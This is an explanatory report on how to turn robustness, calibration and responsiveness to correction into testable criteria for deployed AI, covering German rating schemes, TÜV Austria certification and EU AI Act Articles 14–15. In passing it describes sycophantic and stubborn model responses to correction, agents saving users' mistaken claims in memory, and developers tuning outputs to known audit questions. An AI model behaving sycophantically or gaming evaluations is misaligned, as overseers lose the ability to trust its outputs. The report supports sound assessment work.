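# Operational criteria for robustness, calibration and responsiveness to correction in deployed AI

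## The three properties and how a testable criterion is built

Buyers, auditors and regulators look for robustness, calibration and responsiveness to correction in deployed artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A robust system still behaves within specified limits when its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways. A calibrated system is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. A system responsive to correction stops, revises an output or changes its later behaviour when an authorised person corrects it, but does not give way when that person is mistaken. Vendors use these words for products as different as medical risk scores, language models (programs that generate text) and agents (language models that carry out tasks through other software). An operational criterion replaces the word with a statement about the system that an assessor can check and may find false.

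A hypothetical tool sorts claims for housing benefit. It reads each form and its payslips, decides whether the claimant is eligible, and gives its confidence in that decision. If the confidence is below 90%, the claim goes to staff.

In spring the office starts accepting phone photographs of payslips instead of scans, and the tool misreads figures on creased or badly lit paper, which is a failure of robustness. A later review finds that only 80% of the rulings given 95% confidence were right, which is a failure of calibration. Because of the 90% rule, no staff member saw those rulings. Then a caseworker notices that the tool has counted a student loan as income, against the office's rules, and reverses the ruling. The next morning the tool makes the same mistake with another student's loan, which is a failure of responsiveness to correction.

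### Outliers, shifts and confidence

The phone photographs are a distribution shift, a lasting difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its developers worked with. An outlier is a single input unlike almost everything in the development and test data, such as a claim from a fisherman whose pay is a share of the catch. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car developed for one set of cities. Driving in suburbs or foreign cities is a distribution shift, while extreme weather or a broken sensor produces outliers.

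Some shifts are obvious, while others can't be seen in any single case. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives an example of each. A model that matched certified eye doctors at detecting diabetic eye disease during development could not grade many of the images taken in Thai clinics because the lighting was poor. Another model predicts COVID-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020. By late 2022, a dry cough and loss of smell had become less typical of the disease, so patients with ordinary-looking symptoms no longer fitted the pattern the model had learned.

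Whether an input ought to cause trouble depends on what the supplier said the system was for. The operational design domain is the documented set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), a specification from the German engineering association VDE, takes the term from the safety standard UL 4600 and pairs it with the "operational domain", the situations the system can reasonably encounter. The two can differ. A supplier may document the benefits tool for flat scans only, but people will still send photographs. Some outliers also fall inside the documented domain, such as the fisherman, who is a local resident with legible papers.

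A system's confidence is the probability it assigns to an output being correct, and the system is well calibrated if its outputs are correct about as often as those probabilities predict. Corso writes that if a car's software is 99% confident that it can change lanes safely, 99% of such lane changes should succeed. The usual formulas take a batch of outputs and measure the gap between confidence and the observed frequency of correct outputs, which can't be measured from a single output. A well-calibrated score can still be useless. If a tool assigned 70% confidence to every ruling and was right 70% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose which claims a person should read.

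A system that is strong on one of these properties may not be strong on the others. Corso and colleagues evaluated more than 500 models on three tasks (identifying wild animals, classifying land use and detecting cancer) and found very little correlation between five measures: ordinary performance, performance under shift, resistance to deliberate manipulation, calibration, and recognition of outliers. A few techniques improved all five, notably starting from a large pre-trained model. The models were image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language models, but it is reason enough for a buyer to want separate evidence for each property.

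### Four abilities under correction

"It accepts correction" can mean four things, and a system may manage one without the others.

The simplest response to correction is to stop, or to accept an override, in which a person replaces the system's output with their own decision. Hauschke and Hildebrandt call the wider arrangement "human in command", in which people make the final decision and also choose when to use the system at all. Much of this lies outside the model. For example, if the payment software has already acted on the tool's ruling, the caseworker's reversal changes only a record.

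Another way to respond to correction is to revise the current output. An assessor needs a baseline to measure this, because a model asked to try again often fixes its answer without help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that on naturally occurring cases, a large model resolved 70% of the problems without being told what was wrong and 89% with the user's feedback. A small model resolved 26% and 53%. Only the difference, 19 percentage points for the large model and 27 for the small one, is response to correction. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models do not always fully incorporate even clear feedback. Its experiments ruled out several suspected causes, including the model's confidence and the difficulty of the reasoning, but did not identify the actual cause.

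It is harder to establish that a system keeps a correction later. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) observes that agents can often fix a mistake within a task but lack a mechanism to avoid it in the next session. *TellOnce* (2026) points out that an agent may retrieve an old correction and still not act on it, and that some corrections apply everywhere while others apply to only one project. The benchmark in *Decision Context* (2026) gives the correction on one subject and tests on another, to distinguish applying the correction from reciting it. In the benefits office, the equivalent test would use a different student with a different loan.

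Corrections also may not last. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent that recorded in its written memory that it was in a bathroom with a metal pot full of an unknown substance. It was actually in a kitchen, and the pot was empty. The next update corrected the room but kept the error about the pot. Later the location was wrong again, while the claim about the pot became vague and then disappeared from the notes without an explicit correction. An assessor who read only the last version might well conclude that the agent had corrected its error about the pot.

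The fourth ability is to resist a mistaken correction. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) defines two ways to go wrong. An output is sycophantic if it repeats a wrong answer that the user asserted. It is stubborn if it repeats the model's own earlier answer when new evidence supports a different one. Changing to a third, wrong answer does not count as successful updating. These definitions are useful beyond the paper's benchmark, which leaves out the case that matters most in the benefits office, where the model's answer is wrong from the start and a person then corrects it.

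A test that scores only one of the two errors rewards the other. For example, a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on sycophancy. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction when a model had no room to finish its reasoning, but not when it could reply at full length. It recommends reporting both how often pushback leads a model to correct a wrong answer and how often it leads the model to abandon a right one. These errors matter more when a system has memory, because a system that saves corrections will also save mistaken ones. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), agents saved users' mistaken claims in their notes, which caused failures in later conversations. Editing the notes worked better than retracting the claim in conversation.

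In use, the three properties operate in sequence. When the fisherman's claim arrives, the tool reports suitably low confidence, and a caseworker receives the file and decides it. That decision then has to change the payment and, ideally, how the tool handles the next fisherman's claim. *Measuring Robustness*, a guidance card for UK defence projects, recommends a similar fallback, in which a system that receives unexpected input switches to a predefined safe mode or passes the matter to a human operator. The sequence is most vulnerable at the confidence step. A tool can be well calibrated over ten thousand ordinary claims and still assign 97% confidence to the one it has no basis for judging, so the caseworker never sees that claim and cannot correct the result.

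### From a vague claim to a testable one

The same defence card quotes the UK's requirement that a system be "sufficiently robust" to perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters". Nobody can test this requirement because it does not specify which changes the system must withstand or which performance parameters are acceptable.

Freiesleben and Grote explain why the trouble lies in the word itself. In everyday speech "robust" describes one thing, like a coffee machine. To put the word to work, they argue, one has to name a target (what should stay stable), a modifier (what changes), a domain (how far it changes) and a tolerance (how much movement in the target is acceptable). In symbols, T is robust to M over the domain D with tolerance α if

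d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d is the distance between the target's normal value and its value once someone has set the modifier to m. Let T be the share of claims that the tool sorts correctly, let M be the way claimants capture their documents, and let α be two percentage points. Suppose the tool scores 95% on scans, 95% on photographs taken in daylight and 92% on photographs taken indoors. The average loss on photographs is 1.5 points, which sounds like a pass. The tool fails, because the definition says "every" and the indoor loss is three points.

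The formula measures only stability, so a tool that was right 60% of the time in all conditions would satisfy it. A usable claim also needs a minimum accuracy. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) include one in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, where their example is an image classifier that must stay above a set accuracy when testers add random noise of a stated severity. They stress that the result holds only for that condition, so blur, fog and changed lighting each need their own test.

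To build a testable criterion, a buyer specifies the object tested, the condition, the measure and the acceptance threshold, which is the value the system must reach to pass. The table specifies all four for the benefits tool, using invented figures.

| Vague claim | Object | Condition | Measure | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tool is robust." | The whole tool, current version, including the software that reads documents | 2,000 past claims, resubmitted as indoor phone photographs | Share sorted as two caseworkers would sort them | At least 94%, and at most 2 points below the result on scans |
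| "Its confidence scores are reliable." | The confidence attached to each ruling | All rulings from the last quarter with confidence of 90% or more | Gap between average confidence and the share that a full review upholds | At most 3 points |
| "It learns from staff." | The tool together with its stored corrections | One correction, then a week later and without a reminder, 30 new claims to which it applies and 30 similar ones to which it does not | Share of each group handled properly | At least 27 of 30 in both groups |

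Each cell is a contestable choice. Most researchers measure robustness by accuracy, for example, but *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* objects that this has no theoretical justification. Thresholds depend on how the model is used. Freiesleben and Grote would allow far less movement in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters email from fraudulent academic publishers. Sample size also matters, because a tool that handles 27 of 30 claims properly could have a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 98%. The last row covers only whether the tool keeps a correction; overrides, revisions and mistaken corrections would each need their own row.

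If the tool fails on photographs, the supplier may retrain it on photographs. Freiesleben and Grote strictly separate such improvement from testing. The retrained tool is a new object, so the old test results do not apply to it.

### Tests, audits and what an auditor can see

Filling in the table's four blanks and running the trial is a test. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. An audit is wider, because the auditor gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to see how far the object meets requirements fixed beforehand. For robustness, Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish a test, which yields observations under particular conditions, from an audit, which judges whether all the evidence, including logs, monitoring records and documents, is adequate for the claim. The benefits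 tool could pass the photograph test but fail the audit because the 2,000 claims came from a single district.

The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies an assessment by who performs it. An assessment is first-party even when an outside consultant performs it, if the supplier controls that consultant. A buyer's own check is second-party. A third-party assessor must be independent of the supplier and have no interest as a user.

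It matters as much what the auditor can see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

- Black-box access, or query access, lets the auditor submit inputs and observe outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output.
- White-box access opens the model itself: its weights (the numbers set in training), its intermediate computations, and the freedom to train it further.
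- Outside-the-box access covers what the company knows, including code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least query access, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and the results are faithful to how that system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the results are faithful. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the outputs on exactly those questions and leave the flaw in place. Queries also cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs, whereas an auditor with the weights can search directly for inputs that cause failure. Documents can provide evidence that queries can't. For example, the office's logs would show whether last month's overrides reached the payment system, which no number of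 queries to a test copy of the benefits tool would reveal.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of the most capable general-purpose models, which rise with the depth of access and the scope of the audit. At the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The proposal covers developers and not firms that only deploy someone else's model, but it implies that an audit of such a firm is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a change to the model, the surrounding software or the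 users' habits can make a correct conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

### From value to grade

A buyer comparing products may want a grade instead of a set of test reports. VDE's specification produces one through a chain that the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) introduced. The chain starts with a value, such as reliability. A criterion specifies what fulfilling the value involves, for example robustness and reliability in operation. An indicator is a question that an assessor asks to judge the criterion, such as whether there is a strategy for handling failures. An observable is the concrete finding that answers the question, such as backup components, a fallback to a safe mode, alerts, a log that survives the failure, and secure shutdown with restoration. Each observable carries a grade on a scale that VDE (2022) modelled on the energy labels of household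 appliances.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt acknowledge that there is no deductive relationship between the levels, and that people have to make fresh value judgements at each one. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a method from the social sciences that keeps those judgements visible. Evaluators first narrow a broad idea to an explicit definition, then build instruments to measure it, then apply them. At every stage they question whether the results mean what they seem to. Separating the definition from the instrument lets more people take part in the debate. A tenants' advice service with no view on scoring software may still have a strong view on whether "acceptable behaviour" includes holding up a valid claim for six weeks.

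Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument valid in one context may not be valid in another. VDE's notes on the failure question mention dirty lenses, broken microphones and electromagnetic interference, which suit a machine with sensors, but the benefits tool makes mistakes on clean, legible forms. An assessor could find every one of the listed safeguards in the office and award the top grade for that indicator without checking whether the fisherman's claim would trigger one.

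## How rating schemes turn the properties into grades

VDE SPEC 90012 gives a product five letter grades, one each for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability, and no overall grade. Robustness counts towards reliability, the indicators on human correction count towards accountability, and no indicator covers calibration. A buyer who reads only the reliability grade will therefore miss the indicators on human correction.

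### Five indicators

Five of the indicators that Hauschke and Hildebrandt define bear most directly on robustness and correction. Grades run from A, the best, to G.

| Indicator | Question | What earns an A | What earns less |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1.4 | Is the system robust to distribution shift and outliers? | It tracks changes in its environment and has mechanisms to adapt to them | C if it is robust only in part of its domain, G if it is not robust |
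| R2.1 | Does the supplier's monitoring cope with changes in the operational domain? | Continuous monitoring and testing across the full domain | C for regular checks of key areas, F for occasional testing, G for none |
| R2.2 | Is there a strategy for handling failures? | Backup components, a fallback, alerts, a log that survives the failure, secure shutdown and restoration | D for a fallback, alerts and secure shutdown, F for a fallback and a basic alert, G for nothing |
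| A3.4 | Can a person understand the system's state and take over quickly? | Seamless handover at any time, with tests across the full range of operation | C for sporadic tests, D for no tests, G if the supplier did not design for handover |
| A3.5 | Are the decision parameters open, and can someone change them afterwards? | Good documentation, tools for explaining past decisions, and retraining by the customer | D if only the developer can change them, G if there is no such process |

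R1.4 contains no number, so an assessor can award the A once the supplier shows that the system tracks its environment and has some means of adapting. The benefits tool might earn it with a retraining procedure and a chart of how many claims arrive as photographs, even if nobody had measured its accuracy on photographs. Outliers appear in the question but in none of the grade descriptions. For a B, the system must "reasonably adhere" to changes in its domain, which two assessors could easily read differently. D, E and F are blank, so no grade falls between a system that is robust in part of its domain and one that isn't robust at all.

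R1.3, on the quality of development, comes closer to requiring a test. An A requires live testing across the documented domain and in the foreseeable situations of the wider operational domain, while virtual testing inside the documented domain is enough for a C. The supplier has to justify its choice of metrics but doesn't have to reach a particular score, so the criterion, read literally, would allow an A even if the live test went badly.

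R2.1 describes each letter grade separately, and the grade rises with how often and how widely someone checks the system. A grade of B requires continuous monitoring of only the key areas, so a supplier could leave out self-employed claimants and still earn it. An accountability indicator also covers drift in systems that keep learning during use. Its top grade requires a log of inputs and outputs, and detection and reporting of misuse and drift.

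On A3.4, a handover that nobody has ever tried earns a D, the middle of the scale. A3.5 comes closest to measuring whether a correction lasts, but it grades the means of making a change rather than its effect. An A would mean that the benefits office could look up why the tool counted a student loan as income and could retrain the tool. Nobody would have to show that the next student's claim was assessed correctly, or that a caseworker's mistaken correction stayed out of the retraining data.

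Hauschke and Hildebrandt distinguish three arrangements between people and a system, and they treat each product as having one. Indicator A3.4 applies when a person can intervene in every decision, and A3.5 applies when people monitor the system's operation. An assessor can skip the indicators for arrangements a product does not use, so a single product may never receive grades for both A3.4 and A3.5. Neither applies to a "human in command" product. The two indicators for that arrangement cover the expertise users need and the effort it takes them to understand the system, so assessors do not grade the override itself.

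### From eight letters to one

To combine the letters, an assessor converts them to penalty scores, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. A criterion's score is the average over the indicators that apply to it. The assessor rounds this average to a whole number and converts it back into a letter. In Hauschke and Hildebrandt's example, an A and a B average 0.5, which rounds to 1 and gives a B. The assessor then combines the criteria in the same way, with equal weights, to get the letter for the value.

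Anchor indicators are the exception to averaging. A G on a negative anchor gives the whole criterion a G, whatever the other grades are, and an A on a positive anchor gives it an A. The grading tables include one positive anchor, on the anonymity of data, and no negative anchors.

R1.4 belongs to a criterion called robustness and reliability by design, which has eight indicators. None is an anchor, and all eight offer an A. Suppose a supplier earns an A on seven of them and a G on R1.4, because its system is not robust to shift or outliers. The criterion's score is

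(6 + 7 × 0) / 8 = 0.75,

which rounds to 1, a B. Reliability has one other criterion, robustness and reliability in operation, which consists of R2.1 and R2.2. If the supplier earns an A on both, the value's score is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, which again rounds to 1. The buyer sees a B for reliability.

One of the seven A's may be for telling customers how long they will receive security updates, which carries the same weight as R1.4. Another supplier could reach the same 0.75 with an A on R1.4, an A for its technical documentation and six B's elsewhere. The two products would get the same letter for the criterion even though they would behave very differently when claimants started sending photographs.

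A milder weakness can disappear from the averaged grade. If R1.4 earns a C because the system is robust only in part of its domain, and the other seven earn A's, the average is 0.25. Rounded to the nearest integer, this is 0, an A. But the specification says "rounded to the next integer", which could also mean always rounding up, making the result a B. The 0.5 in its written example fits both readings. A buyer comparing two products would need to know that both assessors had rounded the same way.

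A more basic problem is that the arithmetic treats every step between letters as equal, although R1.4 drops from C straight to G and the technical documentation indicator offers only A or G.

Averaging can still reasonably be defended. If the lowest letter decided the criterion, a supplier that forgot to state how long its security updates would last would get the same G as one whose system failed under any change of conditions, and it would gain nothing by improving its other seven grades. Averaging also reduces the effect of one assessor's harsh reading of a vague description. And VDE SPEC 90012 describes products without setting a minimum level or accounting for how much risk they pose, which leaves companies and public bodies to set their own minimums.

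These arguments support publishing an average, but not omitting the eight letters it summarizes or giving the update period the same weight as robustness. The specification's own anchor rule would solve the problem. If R1.4 were a negative anchor, the supplier in the example would get a G for the criterion, while a missing update period would still lower the grade by only one letter.

In one case, when a product contains several models or datasets, Hauschke and Hildebrandt do give the indicator the lowest grade among them. A benefits tool with a robust document reader and a fragile eligibility model would therefore get a G on R1.4, which averaging would then turn into a B.

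The specification also lets a component's supplier establish grades that the maker of the finished product can reuse without a further check. This works well enough for dataset documentation, for example. It is riskier for robustness, because a document reader's performance on scans made by an insurer is poor evidence of how it will perform on photographs claimants take at home.

### A minimum that depends on the stakes

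A voluntary German standard published in November 2025 adds the minimum that VDE SPEC 90012 lacks. It was developed under MISSION KI, a federal initiative, for systems below the EU AI Act's high-risk threshold, particularly those of start-ups and smaller companies. According to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), VDE developed it with PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and Fraunhofer IAIS. VDE expects suppliers to use the results in tenders and public buyers to use the criteria to compare products.

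Suppose the office is instead buying a program to sort its incoming post, since a tool that decides on housing benefit would probably fall above the threshold. *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes the procedure. The assessor first sets out the use case, including its purpose, components and operating context, and then analyses the protection needs, typically rating each as high, moderate or low. Some dimensions can be dropped at this stage, but reliability is always kept. The assessor then grades the product from A to D, where D means that it does not meet the requirement. The grading uses the same chain from values to observables as VDE SPEC 90012, but a shorter scale.

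A product passes if its grade for each criterion reaches the minimum for the corresponding protection need, and fails otherwise. A high need requires an A. If someone could lose their home because of a misfiled eviction notice, the office would presumably rate the need for reliability as high. A B for performance and robustness would then fail the product, even if its documentation earned a good grade for transparency.

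How much protection this gives depends on which grade is compared with the minimum. A criterion's grade combines several indicators, so a bad answer on distribution shift might be offset by good answers on other indicators before anyone makes the comparison. The OECD entry describes the comparison once as applying to each criterion and once as applying to each of the six values. Reliability has two criteria, one covering performance and robustness and the other covering fallback plans and general safety. If the comparison used only the grade for reliability as a whole, good fallback plans could offset poor robustness.

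A pass means that the documented measures appear appropriate to the needs. The standard does not quantify the remaining risk, so a buyer can't infer from a pass how many letters the program will misfile. The procedure encourages technical tests, but outside validation is optional. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers paid help with the analysis, the grading and the final report. Such an assessment can still be first-party, though a buyer who sees VDE's name on the report might easily assume otherwise.

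The MISSION KI standard also limits how long a result remains valid, whereas VDE SPEC 90012 has no rule for this. A result applies only to the version that the assessor examined. It becomes invalid if the intended purpose changes, if someone significantly modifies the system, or if outside conditions shift materially, for example through drift. The switch from scans to photographs could invalidate a result in this way, and the supplier or the office would have to monitor the inputs to detect it.

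### Targets for disturbances and for confidence

MISSION KI took some of its criteria from *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), an older Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue that uses no letter grades. The supplier analyses the risks, sets objectives, chooses measurable criteria for them, and documents the measures and tests that show the system meets the criteria. If the system falls short of a criterion, the supplier must document the deviation. The assessor judges whether the whole argument is plausible, complete and appropriate.

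For robustness, the supplier has to define an application boundary, the level of disturbance up to which the system should still process inputs correctly. For pedestrian detection, this might be how much of the person is hidden from view. The supplier then sets a target interval for each type of disturbance inside the boundary and tests against it. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that a test can overstate a system's robustness if its disturbances resemble those used in training. An image model trained on pictures rotated by 90 degrees may handle that rotation but fail at 45 degrees. For the benefits tool, the equivalent mistake would be to train and test on the same artificial blur and never test a creased payslip.

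Beyond the boundary, the system must detect that something is wrong, but its output no longer has to be right. The supplier must pair each problematic kind of input with a response, such as passing control to the user, and must test how often the detection works. If the detector is also supposed to catch inputs that nobody has thought of, the supplier must also split the data into structurally different parts, retrain the system without one of them, and check whether the detector flags the missing part as unfamiliar. The benefits office could leave out all claims from people with irregular incomes, retrain the tool, and check whether it flags them. This test is much closer to the fisherman's problem than anything in R1.4.

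The catalogue also has a chapter on uncertainty estimation. A supplier that decides its system doesn't need to estimate its own uncertainty must justify that decision in detail. Otherwise, the supplier must choose at least one metric, set a target interval, justify both, and test on data it didn't use for training or calibration. Poretschkin and colleagues list three standard metrics. In the simple case where each output is right or wrong, let pᵢ be the confidence in output i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong.

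- The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)². Lower is better.
- The expected calibration error sorts outputs into bands of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right outputs in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in the band.
- The negative log-likelihood adds up −ln of the probability that the system gave to the correct answer. It punishes confident mistakes severely.

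A useless confidence score can pass or fail depending on the metric. A tool that gives every ruling 70% confidence, and is right 70% of the time, has an expected calibration error of zero. So does a tool that gives half its rulings 90% confidence and the other half 50%, and is right at those rates. Only the second tool's scores help staff choose which claims to read. Its Brier score is lower, and therefore better, at 0.17 compared with 0.21 for the first. A supplier that reported only calibration error could meet its target with the first tool.

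A good overall figure can also hide a group for which the confidence is wrong. Poretschkin and colleagues imagine a system that detects people and is overconfident about those in bright clothing, yet still meets its general target. They therefore let the supplier name characteristics across which the quality of the estimates should stay constant, and they require tests for each one. Suppose the benefits tool gives 95% confidence to 1,000 rulings and is right on 864 of 900 ordinary claims and 86 of 100 claims from self-employed people. It is right on 95% of all the claims, so it is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is nine percentage points overconfident about the self-employed. The tests find this only if the supplier named self-employment in advance.

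If low confidence is supposed to trigger a response, real-world tests must deliberately trigger that response. In the benefits office, someone would submit a claim on which the tool should be unsure and check that the file reached a caseworker. The uncertainty chapter includes no measures for the time after deployment, when confidence may stop matching accuracy. The chapter on drift calls for regular checks that the application still works correctly, but a buyer would have to make sure those checks included the confidence scores.

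Correction by people falls under another dimension, autonomy and control, which covers how people and the application divide tasks and whether users have enough information and freedom to intervene.

### Testing on an independent sample

The certification body TÜV Austria builds its catalogue around a statistical test. According to *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), the supplier needs a precise definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements derived from the risks, and a test of those requirements on cases drawn independently from that domain. The supplier must reach a numerical threshold, which it derives from its own analysis of the use case and the law.

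The definition of the domain must include the sampling method, because the same accuracy figure can mean different things under different methods. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a factory whose metal parts are 80% blue and 20% red. With a simple random sample, a system that gets every blue part right and every red part wrong still scores 80%. If half the sample is red, a score of 80% means the system is right on at least 60% of the red parts. Neither method is always better, because equal sampling reveals more about errors on the rare group but no longer estimates how often the system is right in ordinary production.

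The sample's score must exceed the minimum by more than chance would explain. If the minimum is 90%, for example, a system that is right on 94 of 100 cases does not pass. A system with a true accuracy of 90% would do at least that well about 12% of the time, but the test allows only a 5% chance of a false pass. With 188 right out of 200, which is also 94%, the chance falls to about 3% and the system passes. An assessor working from R1.3 could treat both results alike, because both came from a live test.

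Independent test data are difficult to secure. Developers should not be able to inspect the test data at all. TÜV Austria's auditors have found faults such as images from one video sequence in both the training and the test data, and operating conditions simulated with image filters instead of photographed. Schweighofer and colleagues also cite a well-known model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its first version used a random split of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, so the same patients appeared in both the training and the test data, and the model could exploit features of individual patients. Later versions that accounted for this performed worse.

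For robustness, the supplier has to describe the abnormal situations it expects, collect test data for each, and measure how well the system detects them. Auditors also examine the system's resistance to deliberate manipulation and the fallback procedure for inputs it flags. By contrast, Schweighofer and colleagues list user controllability, a person's ability to intervene in time, among the qualities that an auditor has to evaluate without a numerical threshold.

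The supplier generally loses the certificate if someone modifies the model without authorisation. Retesting each new version does not fully solve the problem, because a supplier that tests enough versions may get one through by luck. If a supplier tests ten versions, each with true accuracy exactly at the minimum and an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

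Schweighofer and colleagues propose two ways to keep the overall risk at 5%. In fixed sequence testing, the auditor tests versions in order, each at the full 5% level, and stops permanently at the first failure. In the fallback procedure, the auditor divides the 5% among future versions in advance. When a version passes, the auditor adds its share to the next version's. Testing continues after a failure, but the failed version's share is lost. For a supplier that retrains every month, either method requires much more planning than repeating the old test.

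### Which schemes grade calibration

Only the Fraunhofer catalogue explicitly requires calibration, and it lets the supplier set the target. The nearest indicator in VDE SPEC 90012 is A3.1, which asks whether the supplier has defined the expertise people need to judge the system's results. It is meant to prevent overconfidence in the user rather than in the system. None of the criteria in OECD's summary of MISSION KI mentions calibration, even though the Fraunhofer catalogue was one of MISSION KI's sources. An assessor might still raise calibration under performance and robustness.

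The TÜV Austria catalogue covers uncertainty but not necessarily calibration. Schweighofer and colleagues note that there is usually no true value of uncertainty to compare an estimate with, so evaluators check whether the estimate is useful for some task. They might test whether the system does better on the cases it is surest about, or whether its uncertainty is higher on its mistakes and on unfamiliar inputs. These tests depend only on the order of the scores. If the benefits tool's confidence were ten points too high on every claim, the test results would not change. But claims that the tool had only an 80% chance of getting right would meet the office's 90% rule and never reach staff. A supplier could close this gap by including a calibration metric in its minimum performance requirements.

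| Scheme | Property | Evidence demanded | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Robustness | Mechanisms for tracking and adapting to change, monitoring, fallback | A to G, averaged |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Calibration | None | No grade |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | Response to correction | Depending on the human role, a tested handover or parameters that people can change | A to G, averaged, with indicators that assessors can skip |
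| MISSION KI | Robustness | Documents and, ideally, technical tests that support the grade | A to D, then pass or fail against the protection need |
| MISSION KI | Calibration | No criterion of its own | No separate grade |
| MISSION KI | Response to correction | Documents on people's capacity to act and on human supervision | A to D, then pass or fail against the protection need |
| Fraunhofer IAIS | Robustness | Tests for each type of disturbance, and tests of detection beyond the boundary | The supplier's own targets, with deviations documented |
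| Fraunhofer IAIS | Calibration | A justified metric and a test on unused data, or a justification for having no uncertainty estimate | The supplier's own targets, with deviations documented |
| Fraunhofer IAIS | Response to correction | Documentation of how people and system divide tasks and how users can intervene | Documented argument, judged by an assessor |
| TÜV Austria | Robustness | Tests on data from each abnormal situation, manipulation tests, a fallback procedure | Measured detection performance and an auditor's assessment |
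| TÜV Austria | Calibration | Tests of whether uncertainty estimates are useful; calibration only if the supplier makes it a requirement | Threshold only if the supplier sets one |
| TÜV Austria | Response to correction | Evidence that a person can intervene in time | Qualitative judgement |

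## What laws and technical standards require

The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make them accurate, robust and open to human control, though neither it nor any other law requires them to earn a letter grade. The Act's high-risk list includes tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The Act sets no accuracy figure, error rate or reaction time. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight are unfinished.

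### Articles 14 and 15

The Act calls the supplier the provider and the organisation that uses the system the deployer. Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
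- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14's list covers what a person must be able to do but doesn't set how often they must succeed. A supplier could give caseworkers a warning about automation bias and an override button, then argue that it had complied even if they approved every ruling the tool made. A regulator could reply that nobody was overseeing the tool "effectively", but the article does not define that word. The article sets a number only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

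*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight is aimed particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and robustness. In the benefits office, the caseworker's job would be to catch mistakes that the earlier checks had missed.

Article 14 covers only two of the four abilities under correction: stopping and accepting an override. If a tool let the caseworker reverse its decision on one student's loan but made the same mistake the next morning, it would not obviously breach the article.

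*Article 15*, also on the European Commission's site, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and backups or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. The benefits tool would run that risk if the supplier retrained it on the tool's past rulings, including mistaken ones about student loans that nobody had reversed.

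The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the provider to declare the level of robustness against which it tested the system. A buyer will therefore have declared figures to hold the provider to, although the provider chooses the metrics. The Commission is required only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

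Neither article mentions calibration. A provider could declare calibration error among its accuracy metrics, but doesn't have to. The nearest requirement is that people can interpret the output correctly, which is difficult if rulings marked 95% confident are right only 80% of the time.

### When the requirements apply

These duties were due to apply to the benefits tool from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The stated reasons are that standards and national authorities were not ready. For Annex I products, the Commission can limit requirements, including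 those in Articles 14 and 15, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

Systems that reach the market before the relevant date, including later units of the same model, are exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If the supplier sold its first copy of the benefits tool in November 2027 and did not change the design, the office could use it for more than two and a half years before either article applied.

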